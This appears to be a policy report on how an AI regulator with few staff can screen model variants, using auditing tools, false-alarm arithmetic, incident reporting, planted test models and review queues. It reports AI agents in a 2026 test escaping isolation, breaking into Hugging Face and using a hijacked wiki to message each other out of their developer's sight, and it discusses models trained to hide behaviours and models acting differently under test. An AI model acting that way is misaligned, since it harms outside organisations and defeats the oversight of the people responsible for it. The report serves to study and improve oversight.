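Petri, a set of tools Anthropic released in October 2025, needs access only to the model. One AI model, the auditor, simulates a situation and plays the other people in it. A judge then scores the conversation for problems such as deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, which should reassure regulators who don't want to depend on a tool controlled by a company they supervise.

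In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing methods on 56 models they had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. When it could also read summaries of Petri conversations, its success rate fell to 30.9%, but it succeeded on different models. With the summaries, it identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but did worse on a behaviour concerning animal welfare. The study used Petri's first version with its standard scenarios, so the current version may do better.

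The most successful tool had a second AI model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to complete. It raised the success rate to 58.0%, with most of the gain coming from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool hardly helped with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained most strongly to deny it.

These success rates are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. On the other hand, some of the models may have had little to find, since *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven reliably showed their supposed behaviour. Both Sheshadri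 and colleagues and Egler and colleagues used 2025 models as their agents, and today's models would probably do better.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the example office had a screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which is far better than Egler and colleagues' agent.

Dangerous variants flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Harmless variants flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

The office would have 10,890 flags, and only 900 of them, or 8%, would be right. If a reviewer spent half a day on each, they would take 5,445 of the office's 6,000 reviewer-days, leaving enough for five full reviews. For any screen, when a share p of all variants is dangerous,

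share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When p is 0.001, even a small false-alarm rate matters more than everything else. The next table applies the published rates to the example office, assuming, generously, that they hold for all its variants.

| Screen | Dangerous variants flagged, of 1,000 | Harmless variants flagged, of 999,000 | Share of flags that are right |
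|---|---|---|---|
| Example screen | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Auditing agent with all tools (Egler and colleagues) | 562 | 9,990 | 5.3% |
| Refusal test alone (Egler and colleagues) | 194 | 9,990 | 1.9% |
| *TokenScanner* | 966 | 109,391 | 0.9% |

*TokenScanner* has the highest sensitivity in the table, yet checking its flags would take the office nine years.

An office with few staff should therefore improve specificity first. Raising the example screen's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would find 90 more dangerous variants and leave the workload almost unchanged. Raising its specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut false alarms from 9,990 to 999 and the workload from 5,445 days to 950. But a very low false-alarm rate is hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a developer would have to test about 3,000 harmless variants without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.1%. The tests of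 Microsoft's scanner used 13 clean models, Khilar used six, and Egler and colleagues used five.

### Adding a second test

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, its errors are independent of the first test's, and the office runs it only on the 10,890 flagged variants.

Dangerous variants still flagged: 900 × 0.90 = 810

Harmless variants still flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

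The reviewers would now have about 1,310 flags, 62% of them right. Checking them would take 655 reviewer-days and leave enough time for 53 full reviews. In exchange, the office would miss another 90 dangerous variants, making 190 in all. (A real office wouldn't know that number unless it also checked some of the variants that its screens had cleared.)

The second test can be slower and more expensive because it runs on only about 1% of the variants. At $100 each, 10,890 tests would cost about $1.1 million, while testing every variant would cost $100 million.

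The calculation depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors. If both use the same judge, and it misclassifies crime fiction as criminal advice, many of the harmless variants that the first test flags will also fail the second. If half of them did, 4,995 harmless variants would remain instead of 500, and the reviewers would need 2,900 days. The office should pair tests that work in different ways, such as a refusal test and a comparison of activations, and use a different judge for each.

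### The cost of screening

In one of Egler and colleagues' simpler audits, the agent could only read training data and question the models. The audit took several minutes, cost about $1, and detected 20.3% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm rate. A million such audits would have cost about $1 million in 2025, a tenth of the American testing body's annual budget.

The price of running AI models is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later,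 it cost 0.04 cents a question.

If audits followed the same trend, a million audits like those of 2025 would cost about $77,000 one year later. The office might do better to spend the savings on accuracy. It could run ten audits of each variant, and have an eleventh agent review them, for roughly what one audit cost before.

The cost of auditing may not follow the trend, though. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and costs can fall at very different rates even within one subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another.

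The cost of running the variants will probably not fall as quickly as the cost of the auditor, because the office can switch to a cheaper auditor but can't replace the model it is testing. If loading and testing a variant took ten minutes on a chip that rents for $2 an hour (both assumed), a million variants would cost about $333,000.

Human time would still be the largest expense. At an assumed $500 per reviewer-day, checking the 10,890 flags from the first screen would cost $2.7 million. A second test that cut this expense to about $330,000 would be worth buying even if it cost more than the first screen.

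### What screens miss

A screen finds only the dangers that someone has written a test for. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Petri's original scenarios mostly gave models opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so Petri could easily miss other kinds of misbehaviour. Vanschoren likewise notes that fixed benchmarks may not reveal harms that nobody foresaw.

Some dangerous abilities appear only under conditions that a quick test leaves out. The gpt-oss model described earlier became much better at biology questions once it had a web browser. The language of the test also matters. One of Egler and colleagues' supposedly harmless fine-tunes, trained on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. An office that tested only in English might miss a similar problem in another language.

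Effort, meaning the number of tokens a model uses per answer, is the most expensive condition to reproduce. If each variant answers 50 questions with 1,000 tokens each, at ten cents per million tokens, testing a million variants costs $5,000. Allowing 100,000 tokens per answer, about what some models need for hard science questions, raises the cost to $500,000. The office could reserve the longer test for base models and derivatives that look unusually capable.

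The judge can also be wrong. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for monitoring AI in hospitals, stresses that a judging model needs its own validation for each thing it judges. It also points out that many language models learn from similar data, so a weakness found in one is a reason to check others. By the same reasoning, a judge that learned from the same mistaken medical article as the model under test may mark dangerous advice as correct. The office can look for such errors by having specialists grade a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's marks.

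An agent's safeguards may also stop it from doing the work. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 partly because the safeguards on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, kept it from handling ciphers or questions about biological and chemical weapons. A regulator would need special access from the developer or an open model that it could run itself.

Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so recent versions of Petri are designed to produce more realistic scenarios.

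### The case for screening all the same

Even an imperfect screen helps reviewers find far more dangerous variants in the same time than random selection would. After both tests, the example office finds 810 dangerous variants in 1,310 half-day checks. The same number of checks on randomly chosen variants would find one or two.

A weak screen also helps. The $1 audit flags harmful fine-tunes about 20 times as often as harmless ones (20.3% versus 1%). If those rates held for the office's variants, checking 1,310 flagged variants picked at random would find about 26 dangerous ones.

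Screens are also much faster than full reviews. An automated audit takes minutes, so the office could screen a variant on the day it appears and, if it fails, ask the hub to take it down while few people have a copy. When researchers discover a new danger, the office can write a test for it and rerun the screen on every model it has stored.

People may treat a variant that passes screening as if it had been approved, so an office that publishes its screening results should say which dangers it tested for and how many dangerous variants it expects to have missed.

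### Whether reviewers correct the screen or defer to it

Screening works as planned only if reviewers make their own judgments. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who must approve an AI system's suggestions will rubber-stamp them, and cite research on over-reliance. Kellogg and colleagues recommend a system much like the office's, in which a cheap automated judge checks everything and people review the cases it flags. They expect the same problem, known as automation bias, and worry that staff will lose skills they no longer practise.

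Neither paper measures how often reviewers defer to a screen, and there seems to be no published experiment on people who review AI models. The example office's figures suggest that deference could take two forms. After the first screen, 92% of flags are wrong, so a reviewer who dismissed every one unread would be right 92% of the time. Tired staff might start doing that and miss the 900 dangerous variants the screen had found. After the second test, most flags are right, and reviewers would be tempted to confirm them all.

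The office could test for itself whether reviewers defer to the screen by giving the same variants to two groups and showing the screen's verdict to only one. Reviewers would be deferring if the group that saw the verdict agreed with it much more often than the other group did, including when it was wrong. Kellogg and colleagues suggest requiring professionals to regularly do important tasks without AI, which in this office would mean reviewing some variants without the screen.

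The evidence that comes with a flag probably matters too. Auditing agents write fluent reports, but Reed and colleagues warn that an AI model's explanation of its decision may be plausible without being true. A reviewer should therefore get the exact prompts and answers that led to the flag, and rerun the prompts before reading the agent's argument.

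## Catching what the first pass missed

After its two automated tests, the example office has cleared about 190 dangerous variants without knowing which ones they are. It will learn of some after release, when a developer, an employee or a user reports a problem. The office can estimate how many remain undetected and use that estimate to judge whether its tests are good enough.

### Incident reports

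Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't say how many days that allows, but the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, does. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
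|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the developer knows, or has a well-founded suspicion, that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also look for incidents itself, in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers.

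The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It calls for data on them only in reports on incidents that did happen.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a public-safety authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the state. The law counts a loss of control over a model as critical only if it kills or injures someone, although it has a separate category for some models that deceive their developers.

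The AI Act also sets deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They must notify national authorities within 15 days, or two days in urgent cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

People who upload small fine-tunes have none of these duties, so the office will hear about most dangerous derivatives from others, if at all.

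### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

The AI Office had three channels for outsiders when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send it formal alerts.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | The office tells the complainant if the case is outside its remit |
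| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The model developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | The Commission examines the information |
| Whistleblower tool | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others with a professional connection to the developer | Violations by developers of general-purpose models or of supervised systems | The office protects the person's identity |
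| Panel alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Models that pose a concrete risk at EU level or may qualify as having systemic risk | The office decides within two weeks whether to act |

The complaint tool covers only some AI systems. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, plus those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. A user could therefore complain about ChatGPT as a product, but not that OpenAI had failed to assess the risks of the model behind it.

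A company that builds on the model can make that second complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks the company to show that it qualifies, give reasons and, where possible, attach evidence. Neither channel accepts anonymous complaints, which may discourage a small company from complaining about a supplier it depends on. The instructions for the two channels set no deadline for a decision and don't oblige the Commission to open an investigation.

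Whistleblowers can upload documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports.

Panel alerts follow the strictest procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). With all 60 seats filled, an alert needs 31 votes. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, for instance by demanding documents or evaluating the model, or to close the alert. The two weeks start when the alert is complete, so a request for more information delays the decision. A third of the panel can also ask the office to obtain documents from a developer.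 The EU pays experts for tasks the office requests, so alerts they prepare on their own initiative seem to be unpaid.

None of these channels suits a member of the public who finds a dangerous fine-tune by an unknown uploader. That person could tell the download site or publish the finding, as researchers did in July 2026. Their report alleged that Hugging Face gave people access to tools for making sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission said it was examining the findings.

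### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company didn't know which model was responsible, although it later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The models turned out to be OpenAI's. The company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on the two models got out and went looking for the answers to their test. They entered Hugging Face's systems using passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, together with flaws in the site's software. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

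| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
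| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' involvement |

OpenAI made the connection after an alert about another test led its staff to find Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys.

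*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, had both informed them privately before going public, according to Euronext. Both accounts may be true, since a private notice to the Commission needn't have reached Parliament. OpenAI found the connection only a day before its announcement, though, so the Commission can't have known about OpenAI's role for long. Either way, the information came from the company, a week after the break-in had ended.

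OpenAI could have waited longer and still met the code's five-day deadline. It became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, so it had until 25 July, 12 days after the break-in ended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Article 55 applies to models on the EU market, so OpenAI may not have had to report the unreleased model.

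Two employees told executives months before the incident that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. Those employees may already have been able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but the EU's legal protection for whistleblowers was not yet in force.

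According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, so a regulator investigating such an incident should set the period itself.

One disclosure can lead to others. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. If each attack appeared in only one record, a random check of 400 records would have had less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found them because it searched a very large set of records for a kind of incident it now knew was possible.

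In another case that year, the developer's monitoring missed the activity entirely. OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. It is unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any, because nobody has shown that the episode caused measurable harm.

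Uuk reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. Months after the first disclosures, it couldn't be sure it had heard about them all.

### Why reports give a skewed picture

Reports usually arrive after the damage. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may already have a copy by then.

Popular products also get far more reports than obscure ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 reports a particular fault each year. A chatbot with 10 million users would get 100 reports a year, while a fine-tune with the same fault and 1,000 users would get one every 100 years. An office that ranked cases by the number of reports would nearly always investigate the chatbot.

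Many of the reports will be duplicates. Spending half an hour on each of those 100 reports would take six reviewer-days and reveal one fault. The office should group reports by model, version and behaviour, then investigate each group once. Grouping is harder when the reports describe different parts of the same event. Hugging Face saw an intruder whose model it couldn't identify, and OpenAI saw odd behaviour in a test. An office that received both accounts on 19 July would probably have opened two cases.

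Reports are still useful for testing the screens, because they reach the office by a separate route. Suppose 20 reported variants turn out to be dangerous and the screens had flagged 12 of them. That suggests a sensitivity of 60%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 36% to 81%. The estimate also applies mainly to popular variants, since those are the ones people report.

### Rechecking cleared variants

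The most obvious way to find out what the screens missed is to recheck some of the variants they cleared. A random recheck works badly here because so few of those variants are dangerous. The 190 missed ones are spread among about 998,700, so 400 rechecks of one reviewer-day each have only a 7% chance of finding any:

1 − (1 − 190 ÷ 998,700)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.07

The office would need nearly 16,000 rechecks, or more than two and a half years of its staff's time, for a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous variant that the screens missed. Finding none in 400 rechecks would be weak evidence that the screens work. By the rule of three, they could still have missed about 7,500 dangerous variants and be catching only about one in ten.

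The office can do much better by rechecking the variants on which its two tests disagreed. The first test flagged 10,890 variants, and the second cleared 9,580 of them. Those 9,580 include 90 of the 190 dangerous variants that were missed, so about one in 106 is dangerous. Rechecking 400 of them at random would find about four dangerous variants on average, with a 98% chance of finding at least one.

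The office would learn from the result how often the second test wrongly clears a dangerous variant. It would learn nothing about the 100 dangerous variants that the first test missed, which are among 989,000 others.

### Planting models with known faults

The office can also check the first test by making dangerous variants itself. It might fine-tune 100 models to drop their refusals, respond to a hidden trigger or give skilled help with hacking, then mix them in with the real variants waiting for screening. The people running the screens shouldn't know which models are planted, and the office should keep the files off public sites.

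If the two tests together flag 81 of the 100, their combined sensitivity is about 81%. Suppose they have also flagged 810 real variants that reviewers confirmed as dangerous. The estimated total is then

810 ÷ 0.81 = 1,000

With only 100 planted models, the sensitivity could be from about 72% to 88%, which puts the total between roughly 920 and 1,130. That range is far narrower than 400 random rechecks could provide. The office can also see which of the two tests missed each planted model and whether a human reviewer dismissed a correct flag.

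The planted faults may not resemble the real ones. An office can plant only the dangers it has thought of, and it probably wrote its screens with the same dangers in mind. Its estimate would then be too optimistic. The test would be fairer if outside specialists made the planted models, or if the faults were copied from recent incident reports.

The office also has to confirm that each planted model has its fault, because some of the AuditBench models described earlier didn't reliably show theirs. If 20 of the office's 100 planted models were harmless, a perfect screen would appear to have a sensitivity of 80%.

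### Comparing two screens

The office can also estimate the total from real variants alone, using a method biologists developed to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, two screens take the place of the two catches.

Suppose that the first screen finds 900 dangerous variants and the second finds 600, of which 540 are the same. The first screen has therefore found 540 of the second screen's 600, or 90%. If it finds 90% of all dangerous variants, its 900 are 90% of the total:

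estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

900 × 600 ÷ 540 = 1,000

Together the screens have found 900 + 600 − 540 = 960 different variants, so they have missed about 40. Chance alone would shift the estimate of the total by only about 17 in either direction.

A much larger error arises if the screens aren't independent. Suppose that both easily detect variants that answer any harmful request, and both struggle with variants that have a hidden trigger. They will then find many of the same variants. If the overlap were 590 instead of 540, the estimate would be

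900 × 600 ÷ 590 = 915

The screens would have found 910 different variants, so the office would think it had missed about five. If the true total were still 1,000, it would have missed 90. The estimate could also be too high. If each screen specialised in dangers that the other missed and the overlap were only 500, the estimate would be 1,080.

Both screens must test the same variants for this method to work. In the two-stage arrangement described earlier, the second screen covers only the variants the first flagged, so it can't find any that the first missed. The office would have to run both screens on every variant, which is practical only if both take few resources.

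Reviewers also have to separate the dangerous variants from the false alarms. If each of the two screens wrongly flagged 1% of harmless variants, together they would produce nearly 21,000 flags. Checking them all at half a day each would take more than 10,000 reviewer-days. Checking a random tenth and scaling up the results would take about 1,040 reviewer-days, but the estimate would be less precise.

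### When to change a test or a threshold

The clearest reason to change the screens is a fall in the share of planted models they catch. If they normally catch 81 out of 100 and then catch 70 or fewer from a similar batch, bad luck alone would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time.

The right change depends on which models the first pass missed. If most of them scored just below the cut-off, the office should lower it and accept more false alarms. If they all had the same fault, such as answering harmful requests in only one language, the office would need to write a new test and run it on the variants it had already cleared, because a lower cut-off would add false alarms without solving the problem.

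If the screens miss 190 variants a year, a yearly random recheck of 400 would find at least one of them about once every 14 years, and two or more about once every 360 years. Finding one is therefore a reason to recheck more variants, and finding two in the same year would be strong evidence that the screens are missing far more than 190.

If the overlap method gives an estimate of five missed variants but the planted models give 90, the two screens probably share a weakness. The office should first check whether the planted models are simply harder to detect than real ones. If they aren't, it should replace one of the screens with a test that works differently.

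One dangerous model below the compute threshold is only a reason to review that model, but several with similar amounts of training compute would be a reason to lower the threshold or add a capability test. Evidence for raising the threshold takes longer to collect. If the office fully reviewed 20 models just above the threshold and found no serious danger, up to 14% of such models could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14).

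The reporting rules should change because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, so a screen of public variants couldn't have included it. If the rules had required reports of near misses during internal testing, the AI Office could have had a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

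## Dividing the staff's time among the methods

All the methods described so far use the same reviewers. Fully reviewing the 36 models that cross the EU's higher compute threshold in an average year would take the example office 3,600 reviewer-days. Worst-case tests of 20 base models would take 4,000 days, checking the flags that remain after two automated tests would take 655, and 400 random checks would take 400. The total is 8,655 reviewer-days, but the office has only 6,000.

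### Sorting cases into tiers

A tier is a set of cases that get the same depth of review. The example office could use four.

| Tier | Which cases enter | Depth | Time limit | A case moves up if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screen | Every new variant | Two automated tests | Same day | It fails both tests |
| Short check | Variants that fail both tests, sampled variants, credible outside reports | Half a day to five days | Two weeks | A reviewer finds a serious danger that is new for that model family |
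| Document check | Models above a compute threshold, developers with missing or odd declarations | Two days | Four weeks from the developer's reply | The answers are missing, contradict other evidence or describe a serious danger |
| Full review | The most capable models, and cases from the short and document checks | 100 reviewer-days | Four weeks | The office needs to use its legal powers |

The office uses the document check for large models because they have a known developer who can answer questions. It tests the file itself when the uploader is anonymous and probably won't reply.

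Staff should be able to apply an entry rule in minutes. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, predicted that the EU's 10²⁵ threshold would matter more than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because it gives the AI Office a definite cut-off when the office can't evaluate everything.

When the time limit expires, the reviewer has to close the case, escalate it or record it as unresolved. Otherwise a difficult but unimportant case can delay the others.

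Regulators should consider the possible harm as well as the strength of the evidence when deciding whether to move a case up. A one-in-ten chance that a model gives real help with a pathogen is a better reason for a full review than proof that it gives bad tax advice. Some cases should go straight to a full review, such as a very capable model whose developer is about to publish the weights.

### The EU's first written questions

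The EU's AI Office began its enforcement with something close to a document check. On 24 August 2026, it sent developers requests titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler writes. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

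Virkkunen said that some developers didn't get the security questions because the office had already been in close contact with them for months. The copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal inquiries. Selecting developers this way takes very little staff time, since an official can often do it by checking a company's website. But a developer can avoid being selected by publishing a vague summary, and according to Euractiv, many had given only sketchy information.

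Written questions take little of a regulator's time because the developer does most of the work. At two days each, the example office could read 30 replies in 60 reviewer-days, less than it spends on one full review. However, the replies give only the developer's own account, so the law penalises false answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

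The office also has a rough procedure for moving a case up:

1. It starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its first choice of tool.
2. If those aren't enough, it can send a formal request. If a developer doesn't answer, the office can send a second request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports.
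3. If the information is insufficient, or the scientific panel issues an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
4. The Commission can then open proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer gets at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for the last two steps. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators tested. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening proceedings.

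OpenAI and Anthropic are partway through this procedure. After their models hacked outside organisations in the summer, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the office. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, though the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

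The companies disclosed the incidents in July, so about five months have passed without a decision on whether to investigate formally. An office can use the EU's procedure to see which step comes next, but the procedure needs time limits for the regulator as well as the developers.

### How the US vulnerability database fell behind

AI regulators have only a few months' experience of this work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has dealt with a similar overload for years at its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists publicly reported security flaws in software. Each flaw has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. NIST's analysts used to add details to every entry, including a severity score and a list of affected products, a step they call enrichment.

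A backlog built up from early 2024. *Two Months In* (2026) attributes it to delays in renewing a contract and to staffing problems. In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws, 130% more than the year before and, according to NIST (2026), 45% more than in any previous year. But the number of flaws reported grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 it was nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

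On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich, or add details to, every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its new priorities include flaws in critical software and flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and it aims to enrich the exploited ones within a day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST doesn't schedule further work on them. It also moved all unenriched flaws from before March 2026 into its "Not Scheduled" category.

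SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that users lost the severity scores and product lists that security teams rely on to decide what to fix first. They also lost a second opinion, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has already given one. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a flaw that was missed, and it will do so as resources allow.

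The new labels made the backlog harder to see. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) compared the database's public statistics from just before and just after the change. The large "Awaiting Analysis" category had disappeared overnight, although the analysts hadn't caught up. An AI office should publish the number of cases it has decided not to review, so people don't mistake them for cleared ones.

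The overload has continued. The number of flaws reported in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), so even the record output of 2025 would have covered at most 42% of them. In August, NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the database, including how to use AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST has also been using a new tool at the database and has announced a webinar on the early results (NIST, 2026).

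AI is also adding to the load. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security company JFrog examined 55 flaws reported from a single online repository and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes. The fakes had still reached the official database. Fake reports could swamp an AI office just as easily if it investigated every outside report.

NIST was sensible to set its priorities openly, given how many flaws it faced. But an AI office shouldn't copy its rule of starting with whatever attackers already exploit, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its first misuse, whereas a software company can still fix a flaw after the first attack.

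### Why a fully booked office fails

If cases arrive faster than staff can finish them, as at the NVD, the backlog grows without limit. Long waits start well before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, one team handles cases that arrive at random times and vary in length. The average wait before a review starts, measured in review-lengths, is

wait = load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the team's time that the cases take up.

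| Load | Average wait, in review-lengths |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The wait grows so quickly because a team can't save spare time for later. If no cases arrive for a fortnight and then three arrive together, the team can't use the earlier two weeks to review them, and a team with little slack takes a long time to catch up.

Suppose five of the example office's reviewers do only full reviews and together finish one every four weeks, or ten in a working year of 40 weeks. If eight cases arrive a year, a case waits 16 weeks on average, and if 9.5 arrive, it waits 76 weeks, almost two working years. Both waits are longer than interest in a typical open model lasts, which is about six weeks.

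If two such teams share one queue, the average wait falls to about 7 weeks at 80% load and 37 weeks at 95%. Time limits on reviews also shorten the wait, because long reviews cause much of the delay. If every review took exactly four weeks, a single team's average wait would be half as long.

Giving some cases priority shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the rest, and only spare capacity shortens both. Suppose a team is busy 95% of the time and spends 20% of its time on urgent cases. If it always takes an urgent case next, urgent cases wait on average about 1.2 times the length of an average review, and the rest wait about 24 times that length.

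### A division of the 6,000 days

The division below assumes that other staff run the automated screens and handle legal work.

| Work | Amount | Reviewer-days | Main loss if the office cuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 25, at 100 days each | 2,500 | Discovery of dangers that no screen tests for |
| Document checks | 400, at two days each | 800 | Early warning about large models |
| Screen flags | 1,310, at half a day each | 655 | 810 dangerous variants |
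| Sampled variants | 400, at two days each | 800 | Evidence about what the screens miss |
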